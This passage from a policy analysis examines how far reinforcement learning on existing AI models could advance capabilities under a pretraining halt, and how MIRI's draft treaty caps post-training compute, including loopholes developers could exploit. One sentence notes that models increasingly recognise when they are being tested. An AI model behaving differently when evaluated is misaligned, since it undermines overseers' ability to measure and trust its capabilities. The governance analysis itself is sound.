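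With the same amount of compute, Zhang and colleagues got 10.8% better results on the hardest problems by combining mid-training with RL than by using RL alone. A halt whose wording counted mid-training as pretraining would take away this advantage.

### Tool use and larger models

Using tools gives a model another way to combine skills. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person, so repeated attempts limited to one search each would not be enough.

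On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts at each, the original model solved 77 and the RL-trained model solved 81. The RL-trained model gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. It also gained five and lost one on 100 questions that needed two unrelated searches, and the combined ten gains and two losses are less likely to be chance. A third version, trained on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, solved only 73 of the two-step questions. RL may have done better because the model practised its own searches instead of copying someone else's.

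However, supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model on one set of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, while the RL model solved fewer on four.

According to Wen and colleagues, most such research has used models with at most 32 billion parameters because RL is expensive. The evidence from larger models is less direct. OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o3 could have come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones. The trillion-parameter Kimi model's score on one command-line test rose from zero, which looks like a new ability, but the original model might have succeeded occasionally if given hundreds of attempts.

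### Why reliability matters even under a ceiling

Suppose RL never lets a model solve anything that its base model could not solve in 1,000 attempts. It could still change what the model is useful for, because a long task requires many steps to go right in succession. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability:

chance of completing the task = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

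A model that is 90% reliable on each step has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of completing a 20-step task. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 82%. An improvement of 9 percentage points per step takes the model from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 1 step |
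| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same argument more generally, that once a model is accurate, small further gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task it can complete. The calculation is simplified, because real models become more or less accurate as a task goes on and sometimes correct their mistakes. A model that corrects most of its errors would do better than the table's figures.

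Pass@k can hide this kind of progress. A model with 90% reliability per step has a 93% chance of completing the 20-step task at least once in 20 attempts, so by that measure it can already do the task. If a program can check the result, a user could run the model 20 times and keep a successful attempt. This would work for some software, but not for a business negotiation or a laboratory experiment, where each attempt is expensive and a failure may do damage.

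The first row of the table suggests a larger effect. A model that gets each step right half the time would almost certainly not complete the whole task even once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would complete the task 36% of the time. RL would then have made a practically impossible task achievable without adding a new ability at any single step.

In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a model trained with 450 steps of RL solved 28% of new problems on its first attempt, while its base model solved 69% when given 256 attempts at each. Even if pretraining had fixed the upper limit at 69%, the RL-trained model was still 41 points below it. A halt on pretraining would not stop a laboratory from trying to close such a gap, though the cost of further RL might.

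## What further reinforcement learning costs

On most published curves, a model's score rises by a similar amount each time its developer multiplies the RL compute by ten. A laboratory could therefore keep improving the same weights at a steady pace only if it kept multiplying its RL compute. That was easy in 2024, when RL used little compute compared with pretraining. It is much harder once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and some developers had reached that point by 2026.

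### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

The best-known estimate comes from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. The points on each chart lie close to a straight line, so the slopes are easy to compare. OpenAI later published a similar RL chart that also covers o3.

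| What OpenAI increased | Size of increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL slope is about half the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes two with inference and about four with RL, which is how Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match 100-fold more inference compute. As a general rule:

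RL multiple ≈ (inference multiple)²

Ten times as much RL then improves performance about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord checks this against OpenAI's other charts. o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on software and science tests. This supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord infers from the rule itself.

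Early increases in RL still added little to total training compute because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before RL became too expensive to scale much further.

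He also estimates that matching a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a million times more RL. This figure is much less reliable than the 10,000 figure. He gets it by assuming that 100-fold more training compute is equivalent to 1,000-fold more inference compute, a conversion that comes partly from a study of board games, and then squaring the 1,000.

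Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's conversion, tripling RL compute would be only as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1.4. Both estimates could be roughly right for different stages, since Epoch AI's reflects the initial jump to reasoning models, when developers were spending very little on RL.

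### Whether RL raises the limit on inference

The main reply to Ord is that RL and inference compute are not fully interchangeable. Extra reasoning eventually stops helping, and RL can raise the score at which that happens. Suppose a model levels off at 40% however long it reasons, and further RL raises that level to 60%. No amount of inference compute would get the old model those last 20 points, so Ord's exchange rate would not apply to them.

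Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this argument, while agreeing with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it argues that earlier models could not complete many of METR's long tasks with any amount of inference compute. Ord's charts do not establish how large this effect is, because they mostly cover the range in which extra tokens still help. They show o3 reaching o1's scores with a third of the tokens, but not where either model would level off.

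RL can also lower the limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on math problems with at most about 8,000 tokens per attempt. On one set of problems, the trained model beat the base model by 41.3 percentage points when both had 8,000 tokens to answer. With 64,000 tokens, it scored 22.3 points below the base model. It had learned to finish within its training token limit and gained little from extra tokens, while the base model kept improving. Training on easier problems, where attempts rarely reached the token limit, preserved the ability to use more tokens. So the reply to Ord holds only if developers train models in a way that lets them reason for longer, which makes each rollout more expensive.

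Epoch AI and Ord also agree that much of the benefit of RL comes with longer answers, which users pay for every time. They disagree about how long this extra cost will last. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost once the higher price per token is included. A halt on pretraining would leave some sources of these savings in place, such as better chips and more concise reasoning, but developers could no longer pretrain small models to match older large ones.

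### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic axis cannot continue forever, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied where it bends. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained mainly on a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 of them for testing. The scores followed this curve:

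score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, the team found a ceiling of 64.5%, with M = 10,909 hours and B = 1.70. After 100,000 hours, the last term is (10,909 ÷ 100,000)^1.70, or 0.023, so the model has made 1 ÷ 1.023, or about 98%, of its total gain. The table compares this run with one that used smaller batches of attempts for each update and had a ceiling of 61.0%.

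| RL compute (chip-hours) | Larger batches: share of total gain | Smaller batches: share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 79% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | Almost 100% |

The larger-batch run made about half of its total gain between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Another tenfold increase would add less than 1.5 percentage points. Smaller batches look much better early on but have a lower ceiling, so a developer who compared the two batch sizes after a short run would choose the wrong one.

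Other choices also raised the ceiling. Computing the final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer reasoning during training raised it from 61.0% to 64.5%. A larger model reached 71.0% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

These ceilings apply to a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems. A laboratory that adds new problems or improves its method moves to a new curve, so a model that plateaus on 53,000 mathematics problems could still improve with other problems or a better method. That may be why frontier developers still report straight-line gains. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its RL system for the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps".

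The ceiling is also hard to predict from a short run. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run and predicted the rest well. But a power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted an eventual score of 100% when fitted to nearly the same data. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training data and the subject tested. Therefore, neither Ord's straight line nor a ceiling measured on one small model shows how far RL could take a frontier model.

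### How much compute RL has used

Epoch AI estimated the compute behind several reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o3:

| Model | Compute for RL | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | Less than 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than 0.01% |

The Nvidia and Microsoft models needed little RL partly because they first learned from reasoning examples written by other models. DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to how much RL compute a new frontier reasoning model would need. Its RL used about six times the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft agreement would allow for post-training, though this estimate is uncertain. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, a closely related model, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

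OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning (RL) compute o1 or o3 used, only that o3 used ten times as much as o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI reasoned that the largest training runs probably used less than a thousand times as much compute as RL did. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up in about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

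The first part of this forecast fits the public evidence. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The coding company Cursor went further with Composer 1.5. According to Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on an unchanged pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own further training. That is nearly six times the compute used before Cursor's training began, though some of Cursor's share went to continued pretraining.

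The predicted slowdown is harder to confirm because the leading laboratories disclose little about their RL compute. Anthropic's quick gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in mid-2026 does not look like a slowdown. OpenAI's recent progress is a less useful test, since SemiAnalysis reports that the company has fixed its pretraining problems and can improve its base models again.

### Moving chips from pretraining to RL

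A halt on pretraining would free chips for RL. How much this helps depends on how much of its training compute a laboratory already uses for RL. If it moves all of its pretraining compute across and the total stays the same:

number of tenfold increases = log₁₀(1 ÷ RL's starting share)

The last column uses Ord's rule to convert the increase into the number of extra tokens per answer that would bring the same benefit.

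| RL's starting share of training compute | Increase in RL compute | Tenfold increases | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 2 | 10 times the tokens |
| 10% | 10-fold | 1 | 3.2 times |
| 17% (Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1) | 6-fold | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| 50% (about the level of Grok 4) | 2-fold | 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 85% (Composer 2.5, if all of it was RL) | 1.2-fold | 0.07 | 1.1 times |

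A halt in 2024 would have freed a large amount of pretraining compute for RL. A laboratory that already splits its training compute equally between pretraining and RL could only double its RL compute this way, which is a smaller increase than the one from o1 to o3.

A halt might free more chips than the table suggests, because laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final runs behind released models took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A laboratory that used all of its experimental compute for one RL run could gain up to one more tenfold increase in compute. That would be unwise, since RL needs many experiments of its own to find out which problems and graders work. But a halt would make many pretraining experiments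 pointless, and the laboratory could reassign those chips with little loss.

After the transfer, the pace depends on whether the laboratory can keep adding chips. If total compute grows fourfold a year, each further tenfold increase in the size of an RL run takes about 20 months, five times as long as the step from o1 to o3 took. If the halt also freezes the supply of chips, the laboratory can keep training the same weights, but after one year at full capacity it would need nine more years to reach ten times as much RL. At 16 points per tenfold increase, the second year would add about 5 points on a test like AIME and the tenth year less than 1.

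RL alone probably could not sustain the pace of 2024 and 2025 for years on fixed weights and fixed hardware. If the supply of chips grew, RL could continue for longer, but at a slower pace unless the methods also improved.

### Problems, graders and waiting time

RL needs problems that are hard enough to learn from and have answers a grader can check reliably. Epoch AI warns that developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones, and more chips would not help a laboratory that runs out. Problems also teach a model little once it can reliably solve them, so Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

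Longer tasks give less feedback for the compute they use. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord measures this feedback in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Late in pretraining, a model receives about 3 bits from each token. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, however long, and less when the result is predictable. If the model completes a task 99% of the time, the grade gives only 0.08 bits on average, so making a reliable model more reliable takes a lot of compute. Partial credit can provide more information. Ord also cautions that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web page.

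Training on long tasks also takes a long time, however much money is spent. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues made about 7,400 updates. If each update had to wait for a task that takes one day, the run would last 20 years. Their system lets training run up to eight updates ahead of the attempts still in progress, which would cut this to about two and a half years. Training on month-long tasks this way would still be impractical. Attempts also finish at different times, which can leave chips idle. AI Engineer describes how Cursor spreads its attempts across machines to reduce this idle time.

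### Better methods and a fixed base

Better methods could offset some of these costs, and a halt on pretraining would leave laboratories free to develop them. Epoch AI notes that the method Khatri and colleagues recommend has more than twice the slope of an older standard method on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled the slope in Ord's charts, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch's comparison uses much smaller runs than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change a lot. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, so later improvements are likely.

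The gain from each increase in RL compute also depends on the base model, which would stay fixed under a halt. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, varying the compute for each stage. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush at Cursor, likewise reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later RL.

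The best division of compute between pretraining and RL is less clear. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL in the smallest model tested rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training and finds that the best share for RL first rises with total compute and then falls, while pretraining always receives the most. Neither result transfers directly to a frontier model, but both suggest that a laboratory free to choose would keep improving its base model as it scaled up RL. Under a halt, it would have to put all its compute into RL on the old base, and it would fall further behind unrestricted development with each increase in compute.

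## The MIRI draft agreement: a separate compute cap on post-training

A halt could cap the compute that developers may use to further train existing models. MIRI's governance team proposes such a cap in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs, possibly for decades. It sets one compute limit for training in general and a lower one for post-training. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only MIRI's has a strict FLOP cap on post-training.

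### What counts as training

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. It defines post-training as a training run after a model's pretraining, or any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect.

This addition prevents a laboratory from relabelling a new stage of pretraining. Consider again the laboratory that resumes next-token training of its old model on a trillion tokens of new code and calls this mid-training. Under the draft the name makes no difference, because the model is older than the agreement. Only the amount of compute matters. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, the run takes:

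6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is more than twice the cap on post-training, which is 10²³ FLOP.

For models begun after the agreement, the boundary between pretraining and post-training would still matter, because the limit on pretraining is ten times higher. Developers would want to classify as much training as possible as pretraining, and the arguments about mid-training would return. A developer might also copy part of a pre-agreement model's weights into a larger network, train the rest from scratch and call the result a new model. The draft does not cover this case, but could by treating every model that starts from pre-agreement weights as a pre-agreement model.

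Methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts, are not training under these definitions. Developers could therefore keep improving the software around an old model and let it reason for longer. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical agency, would watch for such gains, but the draft sets no threshold to limit them.

### The three thresholds

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and smaller ones need neither a report nor permission.

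To get approval, a developer must submit its training code, data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before training starts. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and can pause training if the model shows worrying capabilities. It can also test the finished model to see whether the thresholds need to change.

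Scher and colleagues set a separate cap for old models because many of them are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of these. The coalition could not stop people from using them, but it could prevent large modifications, because those take many chips, which inspectors can monitor. Weights that companies have kept private are also hard to withdraw. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and that nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

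Another good reason for the lower limit is that the same amount of further training could take an existing model to a much higher level than a new one. Under the draft, a new model would start from random weights and have at most 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, whereas GPT-4 has already had about 2 × 10²⁵.

### What 10²³ FLOP would allow

Take the model with 37 billion active parameters again, and count both the generation of rollouts (2 FLOP per parameter for each token) and one update on every token (6 FLOP). The cap then covers:

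10²³ ÷ (8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is 340 billion tokens, or 34 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half their peak speed. The table extends this calculation to the other thresholds and to a data center with 10,000 chips.

| Threshold | Rule | RL tokens for the example model | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
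|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this | 34 billion | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training run above this | 340 billion | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run above this | 3.4 trillion | 2 years | 28 hours |

Half of peak speed is optimistic for RL, because chips often wait for slow rollouts to finish. At a fifth of peak speed, the 16 chips would need six months to reach the post-training cap, but a large laboratory could reach it in an afternoon. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, so reaching the post-training cap would cost about $100,000.

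DeepSeek-R1 gives a sense of what a developer can achieve with this much compute. The estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would put R1's RL at six times the cap, but DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it used less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version made with RL alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. That comes to 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours. To reach 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the chips would have had to average 78% of their peak speed over both runs, if each can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses that peak speed and estimates that DeepSeek achieved only about 23% of it in pretraining the base model. At the same rate, the two runs would have used:

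R1-Zero: (1.01 × 10⁵ hours) × 3,600 × (1.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.23 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

R1: (4.1 × 10⁴ hours) × 3,600 × (1.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.23 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

R1-Zero would be slightly over the cap and R1 at about half of it. If chip utilization was lower during RL than during pretraining, both runs might have complied. So the cap is roughly the amount of RL compute it took to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model.

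Several of the other training runs described earlier would comply easily:

| RL run | Estimated compute | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks | Less than 10²¹ FLOP | No report needed |
| Llama 3.3 70B on bug fixes | Up to 7 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| ether0, final stage | About 4 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5 × 10²² | Approval needed |
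| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 1.3 × 10²³ | Slightly over the cap |
| RL equal to GPT-4's pretraining | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 times the cap |

The cap would therefore stop a laboratory from simply scaling up RL compute, but it would do much less to stop training on new kinds of task. If a frontier model has already had 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, another 10²³ FLOP is 1% more. At 16 points per tenfold increase, that would add less than a tenth of a point on a test like AIME. Yet the Kimi team raised its model's score on SWE-Marathon from 5% to 25% with less than a hundredth of the cap. That gain came from well-made problems of a kind the model could still learn from.

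### Approved techniques and restricted research

The draft also limits the methods that developers may use. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body maintains. MIRI expects the list to consist of methods that existed before the agreement, so a newer method would be evidence of illegal research. For example, inspectors would reject a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP that used a new RL algorithm that learned twice as much from each rollout, even though the run was below the cap. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an AI system could review the code and report only what bears on compliance, which would help protect trade secrets.

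A separate article restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts research on better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

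Chip monitoring would not be enough to enforce these restrictions. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which a training run would need approval. The coalition would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work.

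Training data are a bigger gap for post-training. The definition of AI methods includes ways of selecting and generating data, but a developer does not need a new method to write better problems. The Kimi team's 1,700 tasks, for example, came from human experts. Scher acknowledges that data improvements could be hard to define and detect, and suggests restricting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that produce it or the subjects it covers.

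Scher also gives an example of a stricter rule, intended to prevent models that can automate AI research. Code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below some level on tests of AI research. If the 5% limit applied to each run, it would rule out the Kimi and Llama experiments. If it applied to all the data ever used to train a model, a run entirely on code could add little to the total. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so another 340 billion would be about 2% of its data. Scher points out that the limit on test scores has a different weakness, because nobody can yet establish the most that a model is capable of.

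### Exemptions for medicine and other uses

The technical body could authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto any exemption. An exemption might allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives "narrow safety or medical purposes" as examples.

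A companion version on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same thresholds but different procedures. Exemptions would need a two-thirds vote of the agreement's executive council. A run that required approval would receive it automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. Automatic approval would keep medical research moving, but it could also allow a doubtful run when inspectors had too many applications to review in time.

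Neither version limits how capable the starting model may be or requires tests of whether it improves outside the exempt field. It is also unclear whether an exemption lifts the post-training cap. For example, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing frontier model on medicine would exceed the cap fivefold, but an exempt run of that size may have a presumption of approval. The drafters could fix this by stating that the presumption ends at 10²³ FLOP for existing models.

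Much medical fine-tuning would not need an exemption in the first place. If a model with 27 billion parameters learns from 400,000 medical questions, about as many as Google added for MedGemma, and each comes to 2,000 tokens with its answer, the training takes:

6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A developer could do this nearly eighty times before reaching the level that requires approval. The final stage of ether0's training would need approval but no exemption. So exemptions from the cap would mostly benefit developers training very large models on a lot of specialist data. Those are also the cases where it would be hardest to keep the effects narrow.

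The coalition could restrict larger exemptions to models well below the frontier, or withdraw an exemption if tests showed that the model had improved far outside the exempt field. Scher proposes similar tests to detect gains that a developer's declared training does not explain, but treats such a gain as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a violation, because researchers cannot predict precisely how training will affect capabilities, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

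### Whether rollouts count

The draft includes RL in its definition of a training run but does not specify whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts towards the cap. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting in general still has technical ambiguities.

If only the updates counted, the example model could train on 450 billion tokens instead of 340 billion. The difference is much larger when a developer discards most of the rollouts. If the model generates ten rollouts for every one it learns from, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token in the final training data, and the update takes 6. A rule that counted only updates would then leave out 77% of the compute.

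A laboratory could also split the work in two. It could have its old model attempt millions of problems in March, which would be legal because it counts as running an existing model, then fine-tune the model on the best answers in April. The best fix is to count all the compute used to produce the training data, including discarded attempts and any AI graders. Inspectors would already have access to the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and could ask where that data came from. The rule would need an exception for text that a model had produced in ordinary use, since developers could not reconstruct how much compute it had all taken.

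### One run or many

The cap applies to "any post-training run", so a developer could finish a run of 9 × 10²² FLOP and start another from the resulting weights. Ten such runs would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones, but they would have no such power over runs below 10²² FLOP. A hundred runs just under that level would total almost 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times the cap. The draft also does not define where one run ends and the next begins.

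A running total for each set of weights, covering all training since the agreement took effect, would be safer. A copy would start with the total of the model it came from. The example model could then receive at most 340 billion tokens of RL in its lifetime, however its developer divided them. A developer who had used up the allowance could no longer correct a dangerous fault by training, so the rule would need a small reserve for safety repairs.

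Even a running total would not catch a laboratory that trained several copies separately and combined what they had learned, as ether0's developers did. Under the draft, each specialist copy could use 10²³ FLOP, and the model that learned from their answers would need far less. To prevent this, the coalition could add the specialists' training to the combined model's total whenever the same developer had trained all of them. The rule would be harder to apply across companies, because a developer that fine-tuned on answers from another company's model might not know how that company had trained it.

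### Better methods and hidden chips

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might not survive some technical advances, such as a major innovation that gets far more out of the compute spent on fine-tuning or inference. Such an innovation might arrive with little warning. Suppose a secret project found an RL method ten times as efficient as today's. A run just under 10²² FLOP would then achieve as much as one just under 10²³ does now. The project wouldn't have to report the run, and inspectors would never see its code.

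Gradual progress would also weaken the cap. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the slowest rate, 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10²³ FLOP does now. These estimates cover AI training in general, so they may not hold for post-training, and the research restrictions should slow the trend. The director-general could also lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would need the executive council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

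The agreement also depends on existing models being safe to run. Barnett classifies a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe or to help develop a system that would, even if it can do neither yet. So if 10²³ FLOP of post-training were enough to make a released model capable of automating AI research, the cap would not prevent the danger. Governments would have to control who could run the model, which is much harder because running a model takes only a few chips. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously reach this level. Negotiators would have to make that judgment again for the models that existed when the agreement took effect, taking into account what each could become with further training.

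Secret post-training would also be easier than secret pretraining. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s or their equivalent without monitoring. At the drafters' assumed speed, these chips would take two years to reach the general limit, which the drafters call somewhat impractical, but only 73 days to reach the post-training cap. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach that cap in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities with around 10,000 H100-equivalents but might miss smaller ones. They expect detection of hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit for unmonitored clusters could be lowered to eight chips, which would double the 73 days to about five months.

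### Whether the thresholds are too low

When MIRI explained its thresholds on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who supported the proposal warned that others might dismiss them as too far from existing law. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶, and these laws impose duties on developers above those thresholds without banning their models. MIRI's general limit is 10 to 100 times lower, and its post-training cap is 100 to 1,000 times lower. The commenter thought political feasibility had determined the legal thresholds, and that recent retreats by regulators might even lead people to want a stricter halt. One of the proposal's authors agreed about the legal thresholds and replied that the team had concentrated on safety.

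MIRI argues for low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and because 10²⁴ FLOP will produce more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect than it did in 2025. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI responds to doubts about political will in its 2026 summary, arguing that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. The summary also describes a gradual path that begins with the United States and China exchanging information.

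The argument from uncertainty is reasonable, but it does not show that 10²³ FLOP is the right cap for post-training. MIRI says the effect of post-training compute on capabilities is uncertain. Another commenter questioned whether any cap would be low enough, suggesting that 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. Inspectors could not enforce a ban on runs that small, so the commenter argued for a plan that would not depend on enforcing one.

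Raising the post-training cap would make the agreement easier to accept but substantially less safe. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, a laboratory could train the example model with RL on 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as were used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. With that much compute, it could instead repeat an RL run the size of R1-Zero's about 75 times on the same weights.

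## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss and the replies to it

A cap on compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each FLOP. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A limit on pretraining loss avoids this problem because it applies to the quality of the base model regardless of the compute used, but it leaves RL unrestricted.

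### The proposal

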